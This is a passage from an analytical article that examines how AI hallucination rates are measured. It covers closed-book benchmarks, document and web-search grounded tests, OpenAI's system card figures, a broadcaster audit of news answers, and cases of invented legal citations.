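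A model with Fable's accuracy and Argon's conditional rate would give wrong answers to 4% of the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 0.8% of all questions. No model on the leaderboard combines the two, and doing so may be hard because a more cautious model also gives up some guesses that would have been right. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If one wrong answer cancels out one right answer, as in the net score, Fable is well ahead. Argon is ahead if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

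Secondary reports in November 2026 differed on which Gemini 4 model had the 4% conditional rate. The leaderboard lists both Argon at high effort and Carbon at medium effort at 4%. Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort, so the rate depends on the effort setting as well as the model. Perhaps Carbon reaches more tentative answers when it reasons for longer, and then states them.

The leaderboard's written summary lists only the top three entries for each measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra is not among them. If Artificial Analysis had already tested it, its accuracy is at most 77% and its conditional rate at least 8%, so at least 1.8% of its answers were wrong. The actual figure is probably much higher, since the earlier GPT-6 Astra had a conditional rate of 50%. The same limits would apply to Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released publicly in November. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate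 its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports improvements in coding, visual reasoning and office work, but no result for AA-Omniscience.

### What moves the rate

Changing the questions can alter a model's rate as much as changing the model. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a conditional rate of 15% on the original questions, so about 7.5% of all its responses were wrong. Four weeks later, on the revised questions, this overall rate was about 2%. Removing easy questions should have raised the rate, and most models' net scores fell, but Argon's rose from 42 to 46. The corrected questions, a different grader or a change to the model may each explain part of the difference, but the published scores do not separate these causes.

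Faulty questions matter more as models improve. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, a model that knows every fact and answers every question will appear to be wrong 2% of the time. A test can't confirm an error rate far below 1% unless an even smaller share of its questions are faulty.

Scores on the older questions also show how the best models have changed. In November 2025, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of them (81% of the 61% it didn't get right). GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 57%. By autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67% on the company's last leaderboard with those questions. Its net score was 43, so it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, half of GPT-5's rate. Most of that improvement came from higher accuracy. When Fable 5.1 didn't give the right answer, it still gave a wrong one about 73% of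 the time, against 81% for GPT-5.

MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest conditional rate on that leaderboard, at 1%. Its overall wrong-answer rate must also have been about 1% or less. A model that small can store few specialist facts, so it must have abstained on most of the test. Models can therefore already achieve a low rate of wrong answers, but it is harder to do so while answering most of the questions.

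Longer reasoning can help with that task. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes research by Google and the Technion, an Israeli university, on the difference between storing a fact and recalling it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall about a third of them without extra reasoning. Extra reasoning let the models recover up to 65% of the facts they couldn't recall directly. Some wrong answers in closed-book tests must therefore be about facts that the model has learned. This complicates the theory's explanation of hallucinations as guesses about facts missing from the training data.

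### Open-ended writing

A short question forces the model to state a particular fact or abstain, whereas in open-ended writing it can leave out whatever it doesn't know. LongFact tests open-ended writing by having models explain concepts or objects in detail, and FActScore by having them write biographies. In both tests, the evaluator splits each reply into separate claims and checks each one, which gives a claim-level rate.

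OpenAI ran both tests without browsing when it released GPT-5 in 2025. On LongFact, several models got about 1% of their claims wrong. Error rates were higher on FActScore, at a few percent even for GPT-5. The theory predicts this difference, because biographies contain more arbitrary facts, such as dates and employers, than explanations of well-known concepts.

These rates look far better than those from AA-Omniscience, but they count claims instead of replies, so a long reply can still be quite likely to contain an error. Adding safe and familiar statements also lowers the rate without helping a reader who relies on one of the false claims. A reply with two false claims among 40 has a rate of 5%, and adding 160 such statements lowers it to 1%.

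Rates this low also depend heavily on the grader. If 1% of claims are false, a grader that wrongly rejects one true claim in a hundred will roughly double the measured rate. Monperrus tested how well models could find errors in biographies when given a list of known false statements to look for. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each found 88% of the errors, but about 35% of the passages GPT-5.2 flagged did not contain the error it reported, compared with only about 1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Checking new claims without such a list should be harder.

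The biographies came from MonperrusBench, a small test. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, gave each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the replies himself, so the correct answers are unusually certain. He reports testing 29 models, though his full table has 33 entries. Thirteen of them made no errors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro made four, and Grok 4 made at least nine, including invented awards. Some mistakes were close to the truth. Several models dated his 2008 doctorate to 2007, and others to 2009.

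The test shows that a model can write an accurate biography of someone who is not famous. It is much weaker evidence of how often models do so, because each model wrote only one. A model that makes an error in half of its replies would still have an even chance of making none here. Reply length also matters. The longest reply, from gpt-oss-20b, contained at least ten errors and was about eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, which contained none. The results also predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

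### Hard questions and easy questions

Choosing difficult questions can greatly raise a model's error rate. If a model gets 2% of 10,000 candidate questions wrong, and the test's makers keep those 200 questions and add 200 that the model got right, its error rate on the test will be 50%. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience also favour questions that some models fail, though they select less severely than this. Such selection can also distort comparisons between models, because it raises error rates most for the models used to choose the questions.

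Test makers keep selecting questions this way as models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that models now master within months tests meant to stay difficult for years. When Artificial Analysis removes the questions that nearly every model gets right, the rest are better for ranking models but less like the questions people ordinarily ask. A model's published error rate could stay the same or rise while its error rate in everyday use falls.

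A 12% error rate on AA-Omniscience is compatible with an everyday error rate below 1%. If Claude Fable 5.2 gets 12% of hard questions like these wrong and 0.1% of all others, its overall error rate would stay below 1% as long as the hard questions made up less than about 7.6% of the total. For Gemini 4 Argon, with an error rate of 2% on the hard questions, the limit would be about 47%. But the 0.1% is an assumption that a test of expert knowledge can't confirm.

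Tests of easy questions come closer to measuring that figure. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2026 to measure the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. The best model scored 92.4%, so it failed at least once on about 7.6% of the questions.

The share of individual answers that were wrong could be much smaller. If the evaluators asked each question 100 times and the model gave just one wrong answer to each question it failed, about 0.08% of its answers were wrong. If it was wrong every time on those questions, the figure would be 7.6%. The headline score would be the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from it whether errors recur.

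Easy questions have a different weakness as evidence that hallucinations are rare. A model could correctly name the capital of every country and still invent the birthday of a minor official. Adding more questions about capitals would make the measured rate more precise, but it wouldn't test the model on birthdays. A closed-book test can show how a model handles the kinds of facts the test includes, but estimating an everyday rate from the result requires knowing how often people ask about each kind.

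## Tests in which the model has documents or web search

In a grounded test, the model answers from documents or web search instead of from memory. It has to find the right passage, read it correctly and add nothing of its own. Error rates range from under 1% on some tests to over 50% on others, even for models released a few months apart.

### Where the figures below 1% come from

The best-known hallucination rates below 1% come from a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents and for detecting hallucinations. Each model is told to summarise a text using only the information in it. HHEM, Vectara's detection program, then compares the summary with the text and gives it a score between 0 and 1. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. This is a response-level rate, but it leaves out refusals, so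 Vectara also publishes how often each model produced a summary.

In August 2025 the leaderboard listed hallucination rates of 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast Google model, and 0.6% for a model named Finix-S1-32B, according to a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The test used about 1,000 short texts at the time, so 0.7% means about seven flagged summaries. With a sample that small, the underlying rate could be anywhere between about 0.3% and 1.4%. The 0.7% also excludes any hallucinations that HHEM missed.

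Even if the 0.7% rate is accurate, it was measured on an easy task. The model has the whole of a short text, chooses what to mention, and doesn't have to answer questions about anything the text omits. A program that copied the first three sentences of every article would score close to 0%. A faithful summary of a false text also counts as correct, as Google's summary of the *Encanto* fan fiction would.

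### What longer documents did to the scores

By late 2025 so many models had low scores that the leaderboard no longer separated them well. In November Vectara replaced the 1,000 texts with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and sport. About half are simple, such as a first-person news article about panic attacks, and the rest are complex, such as a manual explaining how the voltages on a chip's pins determine its startup order.

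Hallucination rates were much higher on the new articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, reached 13.6%.

Vectara also reworded its instructions slightly, so the new documents may not explain the whole change. They probably explain most of it, because among the new articles, which all came with the same instructions, hallucination rates were consistently higher for complex texts than for simple ones, and generally higher for longer texts. The old rates below 1% therefore applied to short, simple texts, and several of the strongest models of 2025 had much higher rates on the kind of document a company might want summarised.

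### Reasoning models and the detector

Some of the most capable models did worst. Vectara points out that many of the models with hallucination rates above 10% are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In an earlier comparison, Vectara found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model.

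Errors by the detector could explain some of this. HHEM flagged 3.3% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Even if all of those were false alarms, the same error rate would account for only about a quarter of Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%. Detector errors could explain the rest only if HHEM misjudged Gemini 3 Pro's summaries much more often than Flash-Lite's.

That could happen if the two models write differently. In the panic-attack article, the writer describes lying in bed in a dorm room at 19. Calling the writer a student in a summary would be a sensible inference, but the article doesn't say so, and Vectara's instructions forbid inference. A model that rephrases and connects facts will make more inferences like this than one that stays close to the original wording. Longer summaries are also more likely to be flagged, because Vectara counts whole summaries. Vectara keeps the articles private,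 so outsiders can't check how many flagged summaries contain real errors.

FaithJudge, another test hosted by Vectara, doesn't show the same pattern. Its grader, in place of HHEM, is a language model that is given examples of summaries in which people have marked the errors. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.8% for DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models. These are lower than the rates for GPT-4.1 (11.9%) and GPT-4o (15.9%), which don't reason before answering. The reasoning model o3-mini-high had a rate of 12.5%, compared with 0.8% on Vectara's original leaderboard. FaithJudge also uses different texts, so that gap can't be attributed to HHEM's mistakes alone.

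Comparisons between different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks answers against artificial worlds, comes closer because it lists some models both with and without a mark that presumably stands for thinking mode. On its hardest grid-world tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a hallucination rate of 19.5% without the mark and 17.8% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rates of 20.0% and 17.9%. These tasks differ greatly from summarisation, but the results give no sign that reasoning in itself makes a model less faithful to what it has been given. The high scores on Vectara's leaderboard more likely reflect how reasoning models write summaries, how HHEM judges them, or both.

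### Questions that the documents don't answer

A model has less room to leave out uncertain details when answering a question than when writing a summary, and it may invent an answer if the documents don't contain one. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measures how often this happens in 35 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The experiments processed 172 billion tokens.

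Roig filled a database with made-up facts and then used templates to turn them into documents. Since the database contained the right answers, a simple program could grade the replies, and no language model wrote the documents or judged the answers. Some questions deliberately asked about things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document leaves out. A model that gives a specific answer about something that doesn't exist must have made that answer up.

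The table shows the share of trap questions that selected models failed with the most favourable temperature and hardware. The column headings give document length in tokens.

| Model | 32,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
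| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |

At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 failed on 1.19% of the traps, the lowest rate of any model, while the median model failed on about 25%. The 1.19% slightly understates how often GLM 4.5 fails, because it is the best of several results. At a temperature of zero, the model failed on 1.59% of the traps on one type of hardware and 1.88% on another.

All 11 models that Roig tested at all three lengths hallucinated more often at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, though for one small Qwen model the rate rose by less than one percentage point. None had a rate below 10% at 200,000 tokens, partly because the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 could not handle documents that long. The rise in GLM 4.6's rate from 7% to 70% is more informative, because it shows that a model can accept a document of a certain length and still be close to useless at saying what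 is missing from it.

Models' ability to find facts in documents was largely separate from their ability to admit that a fact was missing. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B would have scored about the same on a test made only of answerable questions, since each answered about 90% of the ordinary single-document questions correctly. But on trap questions, which asked about facts missing from the documents, GLM 4.5 Air failed 3.4% of the time and Llama 49.5%.

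These rates apply to trap questions, which may be a small part of what people ask. If one question in ten had no answer in the documents, GLM 4.5 would fabricate an answer to about 0.1% of all questions, and the median model to about 2.5%. Models also make mistakes on answerable questions. GLM 4.5 got about 2.3% of the single-document ones wrong, though in some of those cases it may have failed to find the answer rather than invented one.

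Roig's experiments took place around Christmas 2025 and included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, tests a similar task with 204 questions about a metric that the long document given to the model doesn't contain. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, made no errors. GPT-5.5 failed on 1.9% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 3.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18.6%. So at least one frontier setup can do this very reliably, although 204 questions are too few to confirm an error rate below 1%. The other rates differ so widely that knowing a model is a frontier model helps little in predicting how it will behave.

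### Temperature

Temperature made little difference to accuracy in Roig's tests, although people who want reliable answers from documents often set it to zero. Roig tested each model at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting. The gap between a model's best and worst settings was rarely more than three percentage points, compared with more than 70 points between the best and worst models.

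Roig tested 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware at four temperatures, zero and three higher settings. Zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 47% of the combinations. Leaving ties aside, it would have done so in about 25% if temperature had no effect, so these counts if anything slightly favour zero. Roig concludes instead that zero can increase hallucination for most models, because one of the higher settings was best in the other 53%.

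There is better evidence for a different drawback of setting the temperature to zero. Some models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. With documents of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its replies at a temperature of zero and 2% at a temperature of 1. Such replies are useless, but unlike most hallucinations, they are obvious to the user.

### What web search adds

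A model with web search can look for answers that are missing from the documents it was given, and on short factual questions this removes most errors. GPT-5 got about half of the SimpleQA questions right from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking got 95.1% right with web search. It adds that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so the model's real error rate could be close to 2%, and the test can no longer measure much improvement.

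OpenAI reported a similar effect for longer answers when it released GPT-5. With browsing on, the two best models got between 0.6% and 1.0% of their claims wrong on the LongFact and FActScore tests. With browsing off, the lowest error rates were still around 1% on LongFact but 3.7% on FActScore. Search therefore helped most with the arbitrary facts in biographies, which FActScore tests.

Google's FACTS tests cover both supplied documents and search. For the document part, FACTS Grounding, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote tasks such as summarising, rewriting and answering questions, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words). It left out tasks that need creativity, mathematics or complex reasoning. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists these scores from the launch of the wider set of tests:

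| Model | Supplied documents | Web search | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 73.2% | 30.6% |

The three models' scores are much closer with search than without it, which suggests that search makes up for differences in their recall of facts. A model can lose marks by declining to answer or by not properly addressing the request, as well as by getting facts wrong. The scores therefore set only an upper limit on the share of replies with hallucinations, and the true share could be much lower. Hacks/Hackers goes too far in concluding from Gemini 3 Pro's overall score of 68.8% that even the best model gets facts wrong about a third of the time.

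### Opening the citations

Search results often come with citations, which look like evidence that a claim is true. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test whether the cited sources exist and support what the model wrote. They instruct the model under test to cite a source for its factual claims. The test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a court would admit testimony that a man accused of assault had said, the night before, that he was about to visit his mother in a distant city. Each conversation has three turns, with another language model writing a follow-up question after each of the first two replies.

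Fan and colleagues grade the replies on law, research and medicine with a program that picks out up to five cited claims from each reply. It searches the web for each cited source, opens the full text, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages. A language model then decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper says the test's answers should not change over time. An older grading method that read only the snippets in search results could easily have missed this error.

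For programming, the grader marks the whole reply as a hallucination if it finds any software package, function or setting that doesn't exist. The programming figures are therefore the share of replies that contain a hallucination, while the others are the share of claims that are hallucinated.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
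| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

Search greatly reduced hallucinations about research papers and medical guidelines. It also reduced them for Claude in law and for GPT-5.2 in programming. Hallucinations rose slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and for Claude in programming, but these increases could be due to chance.

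The rates are so high partly because the test is designed to be hard. Half of the research questions concern papers with no more than 30 citations. A claim fails if the source supports only part of it, and a citation in the legal questions fails if any detail is wrong, such as the year. Many of the failed claims could be true but attached to the wrong source. They count as hallucinations because they are unsupported, so the 30% rate overstates the share of false statements. The grader also makes mistakes. On more than 120 research claims, it agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on whether the source existed and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other about 93% of the time on both questions.

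HalluHard found mixed effects from reasoning. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, but more reasoning didn't consistently lower it further. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near 45% at every level of reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had nearly the same average rate with and without it. Models that reasoned more wrote longer replies with more references. Longer replies can raise rates on Vectara's leaderboard, but length alone doesn't raise HalluHard's claim-level rates because it samples at most five claims from each reply. This may be one reason reasoning looks better in HalluHard. Temperature again made almost no difference, with Claude averaging 60.0% without search at a temperature of 0 and 59.6% at a temperature of 1.

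### Later turns and obscure facts

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. On the research questions, 20% of GPT-5.2's incorrect references from the first turn appeared again in a later turn, compared with 4% of Claude Opus 4.5's.

Copied references are therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. The follow-up questions may also have become harder, since a natural next question about a paper or a court case tends to require more detail. In programming, where the rate fell in later turns, Fan and colleagues do cite a change in the questions, which moved from building a whole program to fixing one function. Researchers could better test the effect of earlier mistakes by asking the same follow-up question after a correct first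 reply and after an incorrect one.

Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions about works of art and research papers, some real but little known and others invented. The models usually did better on the invented ones because they abstained more often. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper appears in the training data just enough to prompt a guess, while an invented title doesn't appear at all. If so, tests that rely on invented things, such as the made-up species names used at the Helmholtz Centre, will make models look more reliable than they are on real but obscure subjects, where people have most reason to use search.

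### What search leaves uncorrected

Search is much better at preventing invented references than at ensuring that a reference supports the claim. On HalluHard's research questions, search cut the share of claims whose reference failed the check from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

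The two failures overlap, because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. The table divides all the checked claims this way.

| Model | Reference missing or wrong | Real source, claim unsupported | Real source, claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
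| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search halved the share of Claude's claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them, but hardly changed that share for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model that has seen only a paper's title and a snippet still has to guess at the details, as it would without search. Better tools for opening documents should reduce these errors, but Vectara's results show that models also add unsupported statements when they have the complete text.

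The errors that remain are also harder to catch. A reader who looks up an invented paper will find that it doesn't exist, but if the model misreports a real paper, the reader has to find the relevant passage to notice the error.

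## Evidence from real use

People who say hallucinations are rare usually mean in everyday use, which tests made of expert questions or trap documents can't measure. A more direct method is to have a model answer prompts like the ones people send to chatbots, then check the answers. Most published figures of this kind come from OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about Claude or Gemini.

### Prompts from ChatGPT conversations

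OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in August 2025, describes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Web browsing was on, as it is by default in ChatGPT. A language model with web access identified the factual claims in each reply and checked for major and minor errors. OpenAI compared the fast gpt-5-main with its predecessor, GPT-4o, and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3. The results come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

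| Model | Claims with any error | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The newer models made fewer correct claims per reply, so they may have avoided some errors by writing less. This can't explain much of the improvement, because gpt-5-thinking made about 6% fewer correct claims per reply than o3, but 78% fewer of its replies contained a major error.

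The figure for gpt-5-main matters more for ordinary users because this faster model answered most prompts when GPT-5 launched. A program called a router chose which model handled each prompt. If gpt-5-main answered 80% of them, and each model's error rate stayed the same on the prompts it received, about 10% of replies would have contained a major error, ten times the one-in-a-hundred mark.

To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted. Their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI then examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

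We can't convert the 75% agreement rate into a margin of error for the published rates, because the card doesn't describe how OpenAI chose the claims to check. The sample probably contained an unusually large share of false or doubtful claims. The grader marked at most about 13% of any model's claims as wrong, so on a random sample, someone who called every claim true would have agreed with it at least about 87% of the time. The check also couldn't reveal errors in claims that the grader missed when extracting them.

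Even allowing for grader mistakes, the true rates are unlikely to be below 1%. For that to be the case, about four out of five flagged replies from gpt-5-thinking, and more than nine out of ten from gpt-5-main, would have to be false alarms. OpenAI's finding that the grader caught errors people missed makes so many false alarms less plausible.

A larger uncertainty is how closely the test matched what users saw, because OpenAI had the models answer a fixed set of prompts instead of checking a random sample of the replies users received. The same card does report such a check for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. In a random sample of replies from early trials on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the most recent GPT-4o. The card includes no such measurement for hallucinations.

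### From typical prompts to difficult ones

OpenAI's December 2025 figures for GPT-5.2 likewise came from prompts meant to resemble ordinary conversations. GPT-5.2 Thinking made a major error in 5.8% of replies. Aigazine also lists rates of 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 7.3% for the older GPT-5 Thinking on the same test, so a newer version can be slightly worse. According to AI News, OpenAI said that replies from GPT-5.2 Thinking contained errors 30% less often than those from GPT-5.1 Thinking, which is close to the fall from 8.8% to 5.8%.

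In 2026 OpenAI shifted to harder prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to the models behind ChatGPT, uses three sets:

- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts;
- conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model;
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

The first set is closest to everyday use, but it leaves out conversations that involve few facts. OpenAI warns that results on the three sets do not reflect how common hallucinations are in ChatGPT.

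GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two updated models, had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had rates more than 60% lower on the high-stakes prompts and about 30% lower on the other two sets. These are large improvements, but a relative reduction doesn't show whether a model's error rate is below 1%. A 60% reduction would bring the rate down to 2% if GPT-5.5 Instant made errors in 5% of ordinary replies, or to 0.8% if it made them in 2%.

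OpenAI also changed which replies it counted as wrong, from those with a major error in the GPT-5 test to those with any factual error in the GPT-5.6 test. A reply with the right diagnosis but a slightly wrong publication date might pass the first test and fail the second.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports only on conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI expects error rates on these to be much higher than in ordinary use. Two OpenAI publications from October also list only a test on flagged cases in their hallucination sections: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

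| Models | Published | Prompts in the hallucination test | Usable as an everyday rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT conversations | Approximately |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations | Approximately |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | August 2026 | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | User-flagged | No |
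| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | October 2026 | User-flagged | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 2026 | User-flagged | No |

Harder prompts make sense for a developer trying to improve its models. If a model errs on 1% of ordinary replies, a test of 1,000 replies will contain about ten errors, too few to tell reliably whether the next version has improved by 20%. If it errs on half its replies to harder prompts, a test of the same size will contain about 500. But as OpenAI's prompts became harder, its tests became less useful for estimating how often ordinary users encounter errors.

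Testing models on flagged conversations can also exaggerate progress, because the test is hardest on the models whose failures supplied the prompts. If an old model and a new one each fail consistently on 1% of all prompts, but on different ones, the new model will look far better on a set of the old one's failures, even though users will encounter just as many errors as before. OpenAI's set draws on conversations with several earlier models, which may reduce this bias, but it still can't include prompts that only a new model gets wrong.

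In the Astra test, OpenAI checks whether the new model makes any error in its reply and whether it repeats the specific error the user flagged. Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat flagged errors, especially at very low reasoning settings. Sol must have repeated some of them, so at least some hallucinations recur when a model answers the same prompt again, though the card's text doesn't say what share do.

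Fortune (2026) reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI carried out its evaluations. According to a disclaimer on OpenAI's launch post, the scores are the highest achieved at any effort setting, so someone using a lower setting may get worse results.

### The 16.7% figure for GPT-6.1 Terra

*Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-priced model that OpenAI released in October 2026, cut factual error rates from 53.6% to 16.7% on OpenAI's own tests at low reasoning effort. The higher figure is presumably for GPT-5.6 Terra, the model it replaced. Both rates come from difficult prompts and could easily be mistaken for error rates in everyday use.

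Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, describes an internal test built from prompts "designed to trick models". OpenAI says in its addendum that its hallucination test used cases that users had flagged. These may or may not be the same test. Either way, the prompts were difficult, so 16.7% is not an estimate of how often Terra errs in ordinary use.

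Blake concludes that Terra fails on about one in six responses and that businesses should expect an error rate of at least 16.7% in practice. The selection of prompts suggests that the rate would be lower, since earlier models got these prompts wrong and a model should do better on typical ones. For example, if Terra erred on 0.3% of all other prompts, its overall error rate would be about 0.6% if 2% of prompts were as difficult as these, and about 1.9% if 10% were.

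The comparison between the two models is more informative. The fall from 53.6% to 16.7% is a 69% reduction, and a difficult test can support this kind of result. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents the model as a significant step up on factuality. The low reasoning effort doesn't make the result unrealistic, because OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 card that the lowest reasoning settings cover the vast majority of ChatGPT use.

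### Audits of news answers

Outside audits are valuable because developers who test their own models choose both the prompts and the grader. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published one of the largest such audits in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and assessed about 3,000 replies. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies.

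That 45% includes more than hallucinations, because the journalists also assessed sourcing, context and whether a reply separated opinion from fact. Sourcing was the most common fault, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of replies. A missing source makes a news answer worse but doesn't make it false. A link to an article that doesn't support the statement is closer to a hallucination, and would count as one under HalluHard. Presenting a commentator's view as fact is harder to classify, since the view may be neither true nor false.

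Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its replies, while each of the other assistants had them in fewer than 25%. Counting significant problems of any kind, Gemini's rate was 76%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the replies, the other three averaged about 35% on that broader measure, so the overall figure depends heavily on Gemini.

The closest figure to a hallucination rate is the 20% of replies with major accuracy problems, which included invented details and outdated information. For example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025. He may still have been pope when its training data were collected, but ChatGPT presented the outdated claim as fact.

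This 20% is close to OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o, which made a major error in 20.6% of its replies to typical ChatGPT prompts. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model when the journalists collected their replies, in May and June 2025. The match may be a coincidence, because the audit covered four products and one subject, and journalists rather than a model graded the replies. But the two results make it unlikely that assistants at that time made major errors in fewer than 1% of replies.

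The audit is weaker evidence about current assistants, since all of its replies predate GPT-5. News is also harder than many subjects, such as cooking, because facts change after a model's training ends, early reports conflict, and a search may find last month's article before today's.

Blake reports another outside study, by the marketing agency First Page Sage, that covers a more recent period. In it, combining web search with extended reasoning brought hallucination rates down to 8.6%, and an instruction to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9%. Readers can't compare the 8.6% with the EBU's 20% or OpenAI's 5.8% without knowing which questions First Page Sage asked and what it counted as a hallucination.

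### Court filings and consultancy reports

The best-known hallucinations are ones that people relied on in public. In 2023 lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The opposing lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. One tracker had counted 1,598 US cases involving invented citations by June 2026.

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government, after Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used GPT-4o.

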